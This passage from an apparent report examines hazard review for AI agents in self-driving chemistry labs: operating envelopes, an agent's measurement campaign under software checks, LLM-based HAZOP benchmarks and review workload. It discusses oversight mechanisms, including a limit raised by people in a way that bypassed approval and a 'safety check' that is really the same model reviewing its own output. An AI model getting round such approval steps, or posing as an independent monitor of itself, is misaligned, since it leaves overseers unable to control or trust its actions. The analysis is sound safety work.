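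A mixture can also be within its limits now but certain to leave them if something fails. The cold, concentrated mixture in the table is at 20 °C, below a 60 °C limit, but contains enough unreacted reagent to reach its boiling point. *Safe-SDL* therefore defines a stricter region that contains only states from which the equipment can keep the process within its limits. Before each command, software would simulate the whole path to the new state.

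In the framework's main chemical example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan and the agent changes it to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented case but names no reaction and leaves deployment results to a later version, so the example is more useful as an explanation than as evidence. A simulation also needs data on heat and reaction speed, which are often missing for new chemistry. When they are missing, *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative limits.

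### A campaign inside approved limits

The dye campaign in Aspuru-Guzik used an approved envelope on a real instrument. The envelope covered measurements, and the agent chose no new reactions while working inside it.

The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine to make a dye. The agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems, including potassium permanganate and hydrogen peroxide, each in four amounts. Four controls brought the total to 28 wells. Chemists reviewed the design. People then filled the plate by hand, let it react for 16 hours, added sodium thiosulfate to quench the reactions and filtered the samples. The agent's measurement campaign began only after these steps.

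Each measurement was an injection of a tiny sample into an instrument that separates a mixture and helps identify its components. The agent drafted the limits for the campaign from the researcher's requirements. An approval card showed the researcher the objective, the permitted wells, the method and the maximum number of injections. The researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. Software then checked each request against the approved limits, and nobody had to sign off individual measurements.

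Letting the agent draft its own limits for injections seems harmless. For reactions, a chemist should work out the limits from the hazard data before reading the agent's draft, because omissions are easy to miss in a draft that looks sensible.

The agent made 465 calls to its software tools in the main campaign room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not switched on the agent's permission to act | 1 |
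| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

The checks refused 12 of 465 calls, or under 3%, but many of the 465 only read or analysed data. Ten of the refusals came when the agent was submitting wells. It got 31 injections onto the instrument, so the checks stopped roughly a quarter of its attempts.

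Most of the refusals prevented duplicates or clashes over the instrument. None of them involved the agent trying to measure a forbidden well, use an unapproved method or exceed the injection limit. That is a good result for this agent, but the campaign therefore hardly tested whether the boundary would hold. When the agent found that it lacked permission, it posted its request for the researcher to review, as a laboratory would want.

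The limit also did not include 11 single injections that the agent had submitted before the researcher approved the campaign. With reactions, a laboratory would need to count everything the agent ran, however it was submitted.

The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and identified permanganate as the best oxidant by a wide margin. Its safety results are harder to apply elsewhere. Aspuru-Guzik calls the checks "operational rather than chemical", because they only control which actions reach the instrument. A badly chosen reaction could hurt someone, while a badly chosen measurement might only waste a few minutes. The team suggests adding a chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits. It also plans a version in which the agent selects the next reaction conditions, which would be a much more relevant test.

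### Raising a limit after approval

The researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 mid-campaign so that every well would be measured. The change bypassed the approval step because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, and the software would not accept a second campaign for the same experiment. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the old limit would have been enough.

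This was a failure of change management by the people who designed and used the system; the agent did not raise its own limit. The designers provided no way to make an ordinary request, and the users bypassed the approval step when they could have stopped and fixed the problem.

Software checks enforce whatever limit is in the record. If someone mistakenly changed an approved reaction temperature limit from 60 °C to 90 °C, the checks would enforce 90 °C just as reliably.

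The Molecular Foundry's experience suggests that requests to widen limits are common, so a system for agents should treat amendments as routine. The CSB's 2001 bulletin quotes industry advice on "variances", which are planned departures from normal operation. Whoever proposes one should explain what will change and why, consider safety, health and the environment, and state the control measures and how long the variance will last. A manager at a suitable level then approves it, and the plant keeps a record.

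This would take two or three lines for ten more injections, but for a higher concentration someone would have to recalculate the table above. The system could also store each approved version of the limits and stop the agent if the limits in use didn't match. People could still change the limits quickly, but only through the approval step.

### Envelopes that are too wide

An envelope based on average results will be too wide. Suppose a laboratory includes every condition at which the average peak temperature is at or below the limit. Where the average equals the limit, about half of the runs will exceed it.

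Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010) describes this problem in drug development. In one study of a synthesis, which varied four settings and had four quality requirements, even the best settings had only about a 60–70% chance of meeting all four requirements at once. The chance can be this low even when each requirement looks fairly safe, because four independent requirements that are each met 90% of the time are all met together only 66% of the time. A larger set of experiments and 30% less variation in the process would have raised the best chance to 95% or more. In *The ICH Q8 Definition of Design Space*, Lief (2009) compared the two ways of drawing the region and also found that the one based on averages made it too large.

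The better method estimates, for each condition, the probability that a run will meet every requirement, and includes only conditions above a chosen level. For safety limits, 95% would be much too low, since one run in 20 could exceed them. Even at 99.9%, an agent that ran 1,000 experiments at the edge of the approved range would exceed a limit about once. Exceeding a limit need not cause an accident if the limit includes a safety margin.

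An agent may well spend much of its time near the edge of the approved region. If yield improves with concentration, for example, an agent looking for a high yield will move towards the maximum allowed concentration. A region that is safe on average could therefore be riskier in use.

The size of the limits can also change how an agent behaves. In the replays of the dye data, when the limit was tight, the agent chose wells that it expected to be informative and usually reached the best one by about its seventh injection. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at its 21st. Aspuru-Guzik's team tried the larger limit only once, so the pattern may not be general. But an agent that is allowed many reactions might run some that it doesn't need, including some at the extremes.

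If the envelope is too tight, though, the agent will constantly ask for exceptions, which brings back the reviews the envelope was meant to avoid. *Safe-SDL* suggests measuring how much of the intended work fits inside the envelope and how often the checks reject safe experiments. It also proposes research into envelopes that expand as the system gains experience. But success inside an envelope may not show what happens just outside it. T2's successful test batches, for example, stopped just short of the temperature at which sodium reacts violently with the solvent. An agent's results can be a reason to ask for a wider envelope, but a person should approve it after looking at data from beyond the old limit.

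### When an envelope expires

An envelope depends on the equipment the reviewers had in mind. ICH allows a company to use a design space at a new site only after considering differences in materials, equipment, staff, utilities and environment. A laboratory needs to do the same on a smaller scale if it replaces a stirrer, moves the work to another flask or connects a second reactor to the same chiller. The agent's requests would look the same after such a change, so software that checked only the recipe would miss it.

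New knowledge can also shrink an envelope even when nothing in the laboratory has changed. Suppose a new test shows that the mixture in the table must stay below 60 °C to avoid decomposition. Five of the nine conditions could then get too hot if the cooling failed, including all three at a process temperature of 60 °C. EMA recognises that companies may need to expand, reduce or redefine a design space as they learn more about a process.

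Gradual wear is harder to notice. *Safe-SDL* recommends comparing the simulation's predictions with the sensor readings and restricting operations if the two differ systematically. If a flask that used to cool in eight minutes now takes twelve, the cooling may have deteriorated or the sensor may be faulty. Either would be a good reason to suspend the envelope until someone finds the cause.

Each pre-approved range of changes should list the assumptions behind it, such as the vessel, cooling capacity, reagent specifications and agent version. It should also have an expiry date, because a new finding about a reagent may never reach the person who approved its use.

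Withdrawing an envelope also takes planning. In Aspuru-Guzik's system, a researcher can revoke the agent's permission at any time, but an injection already running will finish. The emergency stop works similarly, and the team did not test it during the physical campaign. Letting a measurement finish is harmless, but a half-finished reaction may still contain unreacted reagent, and switching everything off could be the most dangerous response. The reviewers therefore need to approve a shutdown sequence for each experiment along with the envelope.

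## Can software carry out the hazard review?

Software can already do useful parts of a hazard review, but there is little evidence that any current tool could review a new reaction alone. The relevant tools are tables of incompatible chemicals, programs that estimate heat and stability, models that trace a fault through a plant, and language models. They fail in different ways when data are missing, as they normally are in research. Stuart points out in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* (2023) that laboratory work is often novel and that the literature chemists use to develop their procedures describes the risks of that work poorly.

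### Tables of incompatible chemicals

The simplest tool sorts chemicals into groups, such as acids, azides and strong oxidants, and stores a verdict for each pair of groups. CAMEO Chemicals, a database that US agencies maintain, works roughly like this. Forty groups need only 820 verdicts, counting each group paired with itself, whereas 5,000 individual chemicals would need about 12.5 million.

Software can use such a table to check every pair of ingredients in a large plan in seconds, including pairs that meet only in the waste bottle. Delley and colleagues describe building compatibility tables into the virtual copy of their laboratory, so the simulation rejects a hazardous combination before any equipment moves. A table with an entry for strong oxidants and sulfoxides, the family that includes DMSO, would have flagged the combination that Molecule.one's chemists removed.

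The table only helps if someone has put each chemical in the right group. *LabBuilder* (2026), a system that generates virtual laboratory layouts, uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to give each item true-or-false labels such as acid, base, oxidiser, active metal and flammable. Its safety rules depend on these labels. DMSO could easily end up with none of them, since it doesn't catch fire until it is close to 90 °C. No rule about oxidisers and flammable liquids would then apply to it.

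Official hazard labels are similarly limited because they describe one substance at a time. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI-designed molecules, sorts 68 international hazard codes into five levels of danger. These codes can show that a chemical is an oxidiser, but not whether it is safe in a particular solvent.

A blank entry in the table is dangerous if it means "nobody has checked" but the software treats it as "compatible". Even a complete table of pairs ignores temperature, concentration and the order of addition. It may also flag every acid with every base, although chemists routinely neutralise dilute acids. If most warnings are false, people will get used to overriding them.

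### Estimating heat and stability

The second kind of tool can estimate the heat of a proposed reaction from the structures of the molecules, then calculate the adiabatic temperature rise. With data on reaction speed and decomposition, it can also assign a criticality class. It can do this for every experiment in a plan, including changes that seem too small to ask a person to review, like Synthron's 12% larger order.

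Software suits the parts of a HAZOP that concern quantities, such as "more reagent" or "less cooling", but it won't identify the risk that someone might connect the wrong drum.

Sometimes a program can't produce an estimate, as happened with one of the sulfur reactions in Kapuscinski's comparison. This failure is fairly safe because the gap is obvious. More worryingly, the same program predicted cooling for another sulfur reaction that gives off heat. At 2 moles per litre in the solvent from the earlier examples, software using that prediction would calculate that the mixture cools by 111 degrees, when it could heat up by about 101.

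The programs in that comparison also estimate energies but not reaction rates, so they can't predict how much reagent will accumulate or how quickly the mixture will decompose. The criticality class often depends on those two figures. The software could assume the worst case, in which none of the reagent has reacted. For the earlier reaction that releases 100 kilojoules per mole, this assumption would raise the estimated maximum temperature from 53 to 144 °C. An expert would then have to review many harmless reactions, but the software would not give a reassuring number when it lacked the data to support one.

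### Tracing a fault through a model

In the 1990s, researchers began to automate the HAZOP. One of the best-known systems was HAZOPExpert, from Venkat Venkatasubramanian's group at Purdue University. Model-based systems typically represent the process as a network of variables joined by arrows, each with a plus or minus sign. More coolant flow lowers the temperature, so that arrow is negative, while a higher temperature raises the pressure, so that one is positive. To study "less coolant flow", the software follows the arrows and finds that the temperature and pressure both rise. It repeats this for each guide word and each part of the process.

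The software examines the last node as thoroughly as the first. It also traces each deviation downstream, which HAZOP teams often find difficult. After a reagent change, an engineer could edit the affected arrows and rerun the whole study.

But signs alone don't show how large an effect is. If a reaction mixture is too cold, it gives off less heat at first, but unreacted reagent builds up and may give off more heat later. One path through the network lowers the temperature and the other raises it, and the software can't determine which effect is larger without numbers. It may report both, which produces a lot of false alarms.

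A missing arrow causes the opposite problem. If nobody has entered a link between water in the vessel and gas production, the software will find no consequence, and the result will look the same as one for a harmless deviation. *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI* calls rule-based expert systems "brittle", partly because they need well-defined inputs and outputs. This brittleness is tolerable for a plant that runs the same process for years. A laboratory that moves to another reaction class would first have to rebuild much of the model, and the person rebuilding it would already need to know the hazards.

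### Language models and the HAZOP worksheet

A language model can fill in every column of a worksheet for a process that nobody has modelled, which makes it the most flexible of the four tools but also the hardest to check.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and sensors. They compared the models' worksheets, which were dozens of pages long, with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% on F1, a measure of similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, meaning roughly that they made sense as descriptions of what could go wrong.

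F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's output that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that appears in the output:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The result depends on what counts as a match. Suppose an expert writes, "Coolant pump stops, so the mixture overheats and the relief valve opens." A model writes the same sentence with "freezes" in place of "overheats". If we count identical words, eleven of the twelve match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 92%, but the model's scenario is nonsense. Measures that compare meanings often give high scores to any two texts on the same subject. HAZOP worksheets also share a format, guide words and equipment names, so two of them can look alike even when they describe different hazards.

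Validity is therefore the more useful figure. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even at 37%, the best validity rate of the four models, about 13 of these would be valid and someone would have to weed out the other 21. The validity rate also doesn't measure how many hazards the model left out.

The models mostly proposed procedural safeguards, such as instructions for people to follow. An automated laboratory may have nobody there at night to follow them.

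When data are missing, a language model tends to fill the gap with plausible text. The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a trial of HAZOP.AI. The application's results improved greatly over a week as the team refined the instructions, but it never entirely stopped proposing failures that weren't credible or drawing conclusions that the information didn't support. In the earlier example of washing water left in a vessel, the right entry was "unknown". A model might write "no hazard" or invent a violent reaction, and either could look as authoritative as the entries based on tests. A laboratory could require a source or calculation for each entry and treat any entry without one as unknown.

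More structure helps with omissions. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, finds that just asking a model to "list hazards" often gives inconsistently structured answers that are hard to trace to the inputs or review systematically. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured tool for a related method of hazard analysis. Ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error, and the model must fill each slot or justify why it doesn't apply. A HAZOP tool could do the same with steps and guide words, so the model couldn't skip a slot, although it could still fill one in badly.

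In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) also tried to improve results through prompting. They split the analysis of a portable water-production system into several prompts, gave the model worked examples and asked it to reason in steps. System experts then judged the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the output. The researchers treat the model as an aid in the early stages of hazard identification. A water system also involves much less reactive chemistry than a laboratory.

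Progress is hard to measure because companies rarely publish their HAZOPs. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a workflow that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin had few industrial worksheets to compare the rows with, so they relied on expert opinion and comparisons between workflows.

### Results with newer models

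GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Lee and colleagues' figures probably understate what current models can do. Tetteh and colleagues found that their tool analysed its own design much better with more capable models. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of 21 principles for a sound analysis and all eight for governing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and three. But the scores depended on certain wording, so they share some of the F1 score's weakness.

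*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent benchmark for laboratories. It covers 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, as seen through a robot's cameras, with safety criteria based on OSHA's Laboratory Standard. One part is multiple choice. In the other, the model has to find the unsafe factors itself, explain the hazard and plan what to do. The last column of the table covers tasks in the two most dangerous of four categories.

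| | Multiple choice | Open questions | Danger level judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0% | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9% | 48.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 67.1% |

The open questions are a better guide than the multiple-choice ones, because nobody in a real review supplies a list of options that includes the hazard. GPT-5.2 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on the open questions, but still far below people. Some of the gap between GPT-5.2 and people may come from reading labels and spotting glassware in pictures, which a review of a written plan wouldn't require.

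Even newer models have been tested on hazard analyses from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 analyses of cars that accelerate when they shouldn't, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.978 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk, but only 0.200 for linking the event's causes and consequences to the particular situation. The best F1 for assigning risk levels, averaged equally over the levels, was 0.261. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous error more common. The share of cases that experts had placed in a higher risk category but the models placed in the lowest one rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

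Car safety has its own rating scheme, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model understands chemistry. As in Lee and colleagues' study, though, the models wrote plausible text that was wrong about the specific case. If they make similar errors in chemistry, a laboratory shouldn't let a language model decide on its own that a change is minor enough to skip review.

There seems to be no published test of the newest models carrying out a HAZOP on reactive chemistry, and they may do much better than these figures suggest. A laboratory could check with fairly little effort by removing the conclusions from its past hazard reviews, giving them to a model, and counting the hazards the model misses.

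### Safety checks inside chemistry agents

Some chemistry agents already include a safety check, but many of these checks address misuse. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes an early example in ChemCrow, a 2023 agent that screens users' requests to avoid helping a malicious user make a hazardous chemical. Another system, CLAIRify, constrains the order of the steps in a synthesis, which is closer to accident prevention.

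Screening for misuse does not replace a hazard review. A request to make an ordinary medicine would pass the screen, even if the agent planned to use a strong oxidant in DMSO. In OSU NLP Group's *Safety Check*, a tool that chemistry agents can call, part of the sample output for ethanol discusses whether it is a controlled substance or a chemical weapon, which would not help a reviewer find out what ethanol might react with.

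AutoLabs, the agent that writes instructions for laboratory robots, checks its own protocols. According to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the model receives its draft again with a checklist covering units, timing, solvents and transfers between plates, and can repeat the check several times. Checks without a checklist were better at catching wrong amounts of chemicals, but they sometimes added redundant steps for adding water. An extra water step might only waste time in most experiments, but it could start a fire if the vial contains lithium aluminium hydride.

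El Agente Seguro addresses chemical hazards more directly. Kang and colleagues presented it in a June 2026 preprint as an agent for chemical safety. Aspuru-Guzik names it as a candidate for the hazard check that the dye-campaign system lacks, but the team has not yet tested the combination. Some of the same people worked on both projects, so the suggestion isn't an outside endorsement.

These checks do not solve the problem of tracking a hazard through a long procedure. Li and colleagues note that language models have trouble planning over many steps and may miss critical safety checkpoints in a synthesis. The quench and the waste container come late in the procedure, and the earlier accidents suggest that a new reagent often causes trouble at these stages.

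### What automation could improve

The case for automation starts with the weaknesses of human reviews. Teams get tired, and each overlooks some scenarios that another would find. According to the Purdue presentation, teams also often underestimate risks because they don't follow the consequences far enough, and the right experts aren't always available.

Software can apply the same rules to every experiment it reviews. This consistency comes mainly from tables, calculations and fixed worksheets, since a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. The drawback is that a wrong entry in a compatibility table will affect every experiment that uses it.

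Recall may be a bigger advantage. In Chemical Processing's *Can an AI copilot streamline HAZOPs*, a developer of a HAZOP assistant says a good study depends on remembering or having at hand information such as past incidents and recent changes. A language model connected to a company's files can search them all before every review. Software that showed Morton's hazard team the old fax recommending more tests could have been very useful, even if it didn't understand the chemistry.

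Searching can also bring in irrelevant material. When the AutoLabs agent consulted earlier validated procedures, its results improved in one configuration and got worse in another. The researchers attributed the decline to irrelevant or conflicting instructions in what it retrieved.

The software costs very little. Lee and colleagues' cheapest model wrote a worksheet for about one cent. Most of the expense is in checking the output. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends five minutes on each of 34 scenarios, the check costs about $280, so a slightly better model could easily be worth a hundred times the price.

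Software is inexpensive to run, which makes it particularly suitable for reviews after a change. For each new reagent, it could recheck every row of the old worksheet and mark those that might be affected. Reviewers often skip this step because it is tedious. A false alarm would waste a few minutes, and an expert would still decide what to do about each marked row. The software should leave a row unmarked only when it has data showing that the change makes no difference.

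### Is a second copy of the model a second opinion?

Plant managers normally want the reviewer to be independent of the person who proposed the change. A laboratory might try to achieve this by having one copy of a model plan the experiment and another copy review it.

Suppose the planner overlooks 10% of the hazards in its plans, and the reviewer also overlooks 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the hazards get past both. If the reviewer overlooks 70% of the hazards that the planner overlooked, 7% get through. In the first case the review removes nine-tenths of the remaining hazards, and in the second it removes three-tenths. (These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have measured the overlap for chemical hazards.)

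Whether a second copy of the model would miss the same mistake as the planner probably depends on the type of mistake. A fresh copy with a checklist has a good chance of noticing a wrong unit, and AutoLabs's checks catch errors like this. But if the model has never learned that two substances react, the second copy won't have learned it either.

The car benchmark offers a little evidence on the related question of whether a model favours output from its own family. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Max and GPT-5.5 score the same answers from two older Qwen models. The two judges agreed with human experts almost equally well, with correlations that differed by at most 0.027. This suggests little favouritism, but both judges had the experts' answer to compare with. A hazard reviewer has no such answer, so the test doesn't show whether related models miss the same hazards.

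Using another company's model for the review should help, though probably less than it seems, because the models learn from much of the same literature. *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (University of York, 2026) reports that tools trained on chemical patents could make the field's reliance on hazardous solvents even harder to break. Two models trained on those patents might both treat such a solvent as normal.

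Two checks can also share a model without it being obvious. OSU NLP Group's tool has its own name and looks like a separate program, but it sends its questions to whichever language model the user enters in the settings. If that model also runs the agent, the log will record a passed safety check even though the model has only checked its own output. A compatibility table has a milder form of the same problem if the agent's model produced its labels.

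Calorimetry and tables compiled by chemists are better checks on a language model than a second copy of it, because their errors have different causes. They cover fewer cases than the model, so it makes sense to use them alongside it and have a chemist look at any disagreement. A human reviewer would also be more independent than a second copy, provided that the reviewer doesn't simply follow the model's draft.

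### Do AI drafts narrow what people look for?

Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that starting from an AI draft makes a reviewer less likely to find the hazards it missed. The draft influences which kinds of hazard the reviewer considers relevant, and checking it takes time that the reviewer could have spent looking for others. A reviewer who does find another hazard may doubt it because the AI didn't mention it. Managers may also allow less time for the review once they see how quickly the AI produces a draft.

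Siddique calculates the combined effect for a person who finds 85% of the hazards when working alone and an AI that finds 65%. For each hazard the AI misses, the four effects reduce the person's chance of finding it from 85% to under 9% (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). Together, the person and the AI find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the person would have found alone. The table gives the results for this and three other arrangements.

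| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 85% |
| AI writes a draft, then one person reviews it | 68% |
| Person does the analysis, AI handles formatting and documents | 84% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One person does the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These results are theoretical. Siddique chose the inputs as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The largest reduction, 0.3, assumes that a reviewer with 30% of the time finds 30% as much. People usually find the obvious hazards first, so the real loss may be smaller. In the arrangement with three people, the AI adds almost nothing, since the same formula gives about 88% for the three people without it.

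The calculation can also overrate AI drafts. Siddique says the draft would preserve quality if the AI alone found at least 74% of the hazards, but the paper's own formula gives a threshold of about 84%. Siddique's model also omits the time reviewers lose on invalid scenarios, which made up most of the output in Lee and colleagues' test.

Most of the experimental support comes from other kinds of work. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment shows that AI assistance can make skilled people do worse, but consultants' tasks differ a lot from hazard reviews.

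Two laboratory cases hint that working from a software draft can lead people to overlook errors. An expert systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs got much better results than the automated system alone, but still overlooked a missing stirring command and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. Molecule.one's chemists checked the plan for 384 experiments without noticing the incompatible starting materials. Neither case shows that the draft caused the oversight, because nobody tested what the same people would have found without it.

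A fairly simple experiment could test Siddique's theory. Researchers could take experiments with known hazards, produce AI drafts of the hazard reviews that omit some of them, and give the drafts to half of a group of chemists. The other half would review the same experiments from scratch. If the chemists given drafts found noticeably fewer of the omitted hazards, the result would directly support the theory.

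Until someone does this, it is safer for the chemist to list possible hazards before reading the AI's draft. Even ten minutes of this would preserve some independent thinking, and the AI could then look for anything missing from the list. This takes longer than reviewing a finished draft, so it makes most sense for new reagents and new reaction classes, where nobody yet has a reliable list to check the draft against.

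## Can the review keep pace with an automated laboratory?

Some automated laboratories run three experiments a day and others run well over a thousand. One person can easily review three a day. Reviewing the fast laboratories' experiments is harder, but these laboratories mostly work in tiny volumes, and at least one reuses a few recipes, which makes it easier to review many experiments together.

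### Experiments per day and hours per review

*How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports that by October 2025 its publisher, Molecule.one, had been running 12,000 reactions a week for a month, mostly in wells of 10 to 100 microlitres. This rate is about 1,700 reactions a day, which would take about 570 chemists running three each.

*Bridging Innovation and Efficiency* (Formica, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from other laboratories. A microfluidic device, which runs reactions in very narrow channels, produced more than 1,500 measurements a day on Suzuki couplings, a common way of joining carbon atoms. The A-Lab, which makes inorganic solids in multigram amounts, attempted 58 syntheses in 17 days. A Swiss laboratory made and tested 144 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into methanol in six rounds of about five days each.

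Other set-ups fall in between. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and U of T Magazine's *The Lab That (Almost) Runs Itself* describes a commercial synthesis robot that runs up to 96 reactions over one to two days.

| Activity | Rate or time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions in microlitre wells | About 1,700 a day | Molecule.one |
| Suzuki couplings in a microfluidic device | Over 1,500 measurements a day | Formica and colleagues |
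| Tests of catalysts for converting carbon dioxide | 30 in two hours | *The convergent laboratory* |
| Reactions in a commercial synthesis robot | Up to 96 in one to two days | U of T Magazine |
| Methanol catalysts, made and tested | About 5 a day | Formica and colleagues |
| Inorganic solids | About 3 a day | Formica and colleagues |
| Rule check of one experiment | Under a second | Estimate |
| Model-written HAZOP worksheet | 20 minutes for about 200 rows | Liang and Sin |
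| Expert review of one change | 5 to 30 minutes | Assumption |
| Mini-HAZOP of one component | An hour or two at most | Olsen |
| Thermal screen of a small sample | About an hour | 300 degrees at 5 degrees a minute |
| Safety testing before a larger reaction | One day on average | Merck |

The review times are much less certain than the throughput figures. Liang and Sin's workflow and Olsen's mini-HAZOP were both meant for industrial plants, and there seem to be no published timings for hazard reviews of an agent's experiments.

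Even so, the laboratories differ so much that rough figures are enough to compare them. At 30 minutes of review per experiment, the A-Lab would need less than two expert hours a day, the Swiss laboratory would need 12 hours for each five-day round, and Molecule.one would need about 860 hours a day.

Fortunately, a single experiment can do more damage in the slower laboratory, the A-Lab, which handles grams of material, than at Molecule.one, which handles microlitres. Toxic chemicals, explosive solids and shared waste are exceptions. Future laboratories may be harder to review. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) want them to run more experiments per hour and switch between classes of reaction with little reconfiguration. A laboratory that did both would generate many more changes that need a full review.

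### One day with 1,000 proposals

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 experiments a day. Software checks them all and sends 10% to an expert, who spends 30 minutes on each. That takes 50 expert hours a day. Another 2% need a four-hour thermal test, which takes 80 instrument hours a day.

The instruments are the easier problem because they can run day and night, so four would be enough. The 50 expert hours would take more than six people working full days on nothing else. If each person stopped after four or five hours, as Bridges and Massello advise for HAZOP meetings, the laboratory would need 10 to 13 people.

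Suppose one proposal in 500 is hazardous and the screening as a whole misses 10% of those. At 1,000 proposals a day, the agent makes two hazardous ones, so one gets through every five days on average. Most of these would not cause an accident, because something else would usually have to go wrong too. But to let through only one a year, the screening could miss no more than one in 730 hazardous proposals (0.14%).

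Hiring more experts would not necessarily help, because no expert sees a proposal that the software wrongly passes. The suggested spot check, in which an expert examines one in 50 of the changes that the software allowed through, would be slow to find missed hazards here. If all the missed hazards were among the 900 or so proposals that went straight through each day, the expert would find one about every 250 days.

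A laboratory could learn its miss rate much faster by planting test proposals with known hazards among the real ones, and making sure the equipment can't run them. Five tests a week would give about 250 results a year. The tests would have to include more than obvious mistakes, or the laboratory would underestimate its miss rate.

### Reviewing experiments in groups

Suppose instead that all but ten of the day's 1,000 proposals fall into ten groups, and that the proposals within each group share a reaction class, reagents and solvent. An expert spends an hour on each group and 30 minutes on each of the other ten proposals, and the laboratory tests the worst mixture in each group. The total is 15 expert hours and 40 instrument hours.

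Reviewing once per campaign could take even less time. In a ten-day campaign, four people might spend six hours each on a team study and order 20 thermal tests, an average of 2.4 expert hours and 8 instrument hours a day. The agent might also make five requests a day to exceed its limits. Each would take 30 minutes to review, and one would need a thermal test.

| Arrangement | Expert hours a day | Instrument hours a day |
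|---|---|---|
| Each proposal separately | 50 | 80 |
| Grouped by reaction class | 15 | 40 |
| Once per ten-day campaign | About 5 | 12 |

These savings depend on the experiments in a group sharing the same hazards. Molecule.one uses only a few sets of reaction conditions, which suits this approach, but its range of building blocks was 100 times wider than that of other large screens at the time. Even if an expert approves the reagents and solvent for the whole group, one unusual building block might contain enough azide groups to be explosive. Software should still check the structure of every starting material and expected product.

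Grouping can also make mistakes less frequent but larger. Suppose every group contains 100 experiments that are either all safe or all hazardous. With ten groups a day and the same rates as before, a hazardous group would get past the reviewers once every 500 days, but then 100 hazardous experiments would run at once. The long-run average is still one hazardous experiment every five days. Whether this is better depends on how much harm the experiments could do together. A hundred small wells producing the same gas might do little harm separately but cause serious trouble when emptied into one waste bottle.

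On balance, grouping seems likely to reduce missed hazards. A chemist who spends an hour on one recipe can check the literature and think about the waste, while one who gets 30 minutes per well has to start again with each well.

Existing projects concentrate human attention in this way. In OpenAI's project, chemists selected four proposals, one of which led to more than 10,000 reactions. A hazard review could start after that selection, because a proposal poses no physical danger until it is run. In the dye campaign, all 12 automatic refusals that Aspuru-Guzik lists came in the first 52 minutes, as did the researcher's three control actions. Later, the agent submitted 13 wells while the researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes. Requiring approval for each well would have interrupted someone about every 39 minutes.

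### Faster reasoning and missing measurements

A better model could make some parts of the review almost instant, but this would save little time if the review includes a long physical test. Suppose a review consists of a 20-minute draft by a model, 30 minutes of an expert's time and a four-hour thermal test. An instant draft would cut the total from 4 hours 50 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, a saving of 7%. Measurement would also have taken most of the time in Aspuru-Guzik's replays of the dye data. In campaigns with limits of 8 to 24 injections, the agent reasoned for 10 to 24 minutes in total, while even eight injections would have taken two hours.

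A model could save more time by showing that a test is unnecessary, for example by finding the result already published. But if nobody has measured how a new mixture decomposes, more reasoning only produces another estimate, and small errors in decomposition data can matter a lot.

In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues discuss two ways of coping with slow measurements in general. A digital twin, a detailed model of the experimental system, can supply simulated results until the real ones arrive, but it gradually becomes less accurate. A proxy measurement replaces a slow measurement with a quick one that correlates with it. Canty and colleagues warn that proxies can work poorly in searches for new materials, because the old correlation may not hold. The same problem arises in a hazard review of a new reagent.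 Either method could help decide which mixtures to test first, but neither is a good reason to skip testing.

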